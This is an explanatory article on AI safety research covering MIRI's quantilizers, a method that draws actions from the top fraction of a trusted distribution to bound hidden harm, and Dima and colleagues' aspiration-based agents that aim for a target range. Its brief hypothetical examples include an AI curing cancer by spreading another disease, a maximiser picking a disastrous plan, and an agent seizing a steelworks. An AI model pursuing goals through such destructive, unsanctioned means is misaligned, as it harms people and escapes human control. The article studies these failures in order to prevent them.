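*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes its researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for how to choose among good options. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of the distribution.

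The aim is to limit harm that the utility function doesn't account for. An AI told to reduce cancer rates, for example, could do so by spreading another deadly disease, but people would almost never choose this, so its probability under γ is tiny.

The limit on harm follows from the definition. An action in the top fraction has probability γ(a)/q under the quantilizer, and an action below it has probability 0. (An action on the boundary lies somewhere in between.) So for every action,

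Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent followed the trusted distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest utility is a disaster. A maximiser always picks that plan, the person picks it one time in 1,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in 100.

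No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. To keep the guarantee whatever the harms turn out to be, a rule must never give an action more than 1/q times its trusted probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the top actions as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that draws ten actions from γ and takes the best also multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten, but its action ranks on average about 9% of the way down from the top, compared with 5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

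*When to use quantilization* separates an action's explicit utility U from an implicit loss that the designer has not written down. To see the effect of q, suppose that under the trusted distribution U is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the implicit loss averages 0.5. The quantilizer then has an average U of 100 − 50q and an average implicit loss of at most 0.5/q.

| q | Average explicit utility | Largest possible average loss | Guaranteed average value |
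|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1, but to find it the designer needs to know how much hidden loss the trusted distribution carries, and nobody has measured that loss.

MIRI also offers quantilization as an answer to Armstrong, because becoming a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it may be a good way to satisfice. If people would hand a task over to a maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most one time in 10,000.

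The guarantee is only as good as γ, the trusted distribution, because it limits harm only to a multiple of the harm in γ. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies γ. The method also does badly when ordinary actions tend to have very low expected utility. If only one human attempt in 10,000 at a hard problem succeeds, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most once in 1,000 attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a q of 0.0001, and the harm could then be 10,000 times that of γ.

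MIRI also mentions that the bound weakens over repeated decisions. When an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the factor of 1/q multiplies with each one. If a disaster takes three unusual steps, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can be 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely to take all three as an agent that samples from the trusted distribution. After ten such steps, the bound is useless. Drawing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

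### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still prefers more utility to less. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe agents for which more is not necessarily better. The user names one or more quantities and gives a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called the aspiration set. To order ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each, the user would write

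{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10},

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score.

Suppose an agent has a target for only one quantity, an average of 10 paperclips. It takes an action after which it could average anything from 4 to 16, depending on what it does next, so its target is halfway along this range. The action leads with equal probability to a poor situation, where it could average 0 to 12, or a good one, where it could average 8 to 20. The agent then aims for the halfway point of its new range, which is 6 in the poor situation and 14 in the good one. These average 10, the original target. The agent resets its target in this way at every step.

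If the agent's preferred action leads to more than the target, the agent can balance it with one that leads to less. Suppose the target is 10, the preferred action leads to 14, and another leads to 8. By taking the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time, the agent averages 10. Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm always meets the target if it is achievable. With several quantities, the ranges become many-sided shapes, but the principle is the same.

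The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the agent ends up around 6 or around 14 and may never make exactly 10. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could choose actions that keep the spread small.

A range with an upper end removes the reason to recount endlessly. If the agent should succeed with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, pushing the probability to 0.9999 would miss the target. But if its only options were a plan that succeeds 99.9% of the time and doing nothing, it would have to do nothing in at least 0.9% of cases to stay within the range. Because the range restricts the result and not the method, the agent could still seize a steelworks in the other 99.1%.

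Dima and colleagues therefore add safety criteria for choosing among the many actions that will meet the same aspiration. One is to avoid situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. This criterion is loosely aimed at the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe. Another is to stay close to a default way of behaving, such as one learned by watching people, which resembles Taylor's trusted distribution. Because optimising hard for safety could also go wrong, the agent should only lean towards safer actions and still choose partly at random. If users can name a harm, they can also limit it directly by requiring that its probability stay below a certain figure.

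A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that asking several things of an agent may be safer than asking one, because it is harder to meet many demands while ruining something that none of them mentions. Armstrong replied that two requirements, E[U₁] > N₁ and E[U₂] > N₂, reduce to one on the smaller surplus, E[min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)] > 0, but this single requirement is stricter. If a coin toss decides which surplus is 3 and which is −1, both average 1 but the smaller is always −1. Dima and colleagues keep the requirements separate, so their agent would accept this gamble unless another criterion excluded it.

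Their agent can start as a satisficer if the upper end of the range is the highest total possible. As the algorithm passes the target from step to step, the range may shrink until its upper end falls below what the agent could achieve. The agent then avoids maximising more often than a satisficer would. This is the opposite of the change Armstrong predicted, but it does not refute him, because he was writing about agents that can rewrite the procedure they follow.

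The proof assumes that the agent has a complete and correct model of a finite world in which it can never return to an earlier state. Every run in such a world ends, so the designer has in effect already set a time limit.

The experiments so far are small. Dima and colleagues generated random worlds with two actions and two possible results per step, to see how many trial policies the algorithm needs before it can start. That number seemed to grow only in proportion to how many quantities were involved, though they could not prove this. They also report that an agent might learn to meet its aspiration by trial and error, without a ready-made model. In the corrected version of February 2025, these results were still preliminary and covered only a single quantity. Some of the safety criteria would also require the agent to learn how likely each action is to lead to each result, which would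 be hard for an agent that sends emails and edits files.
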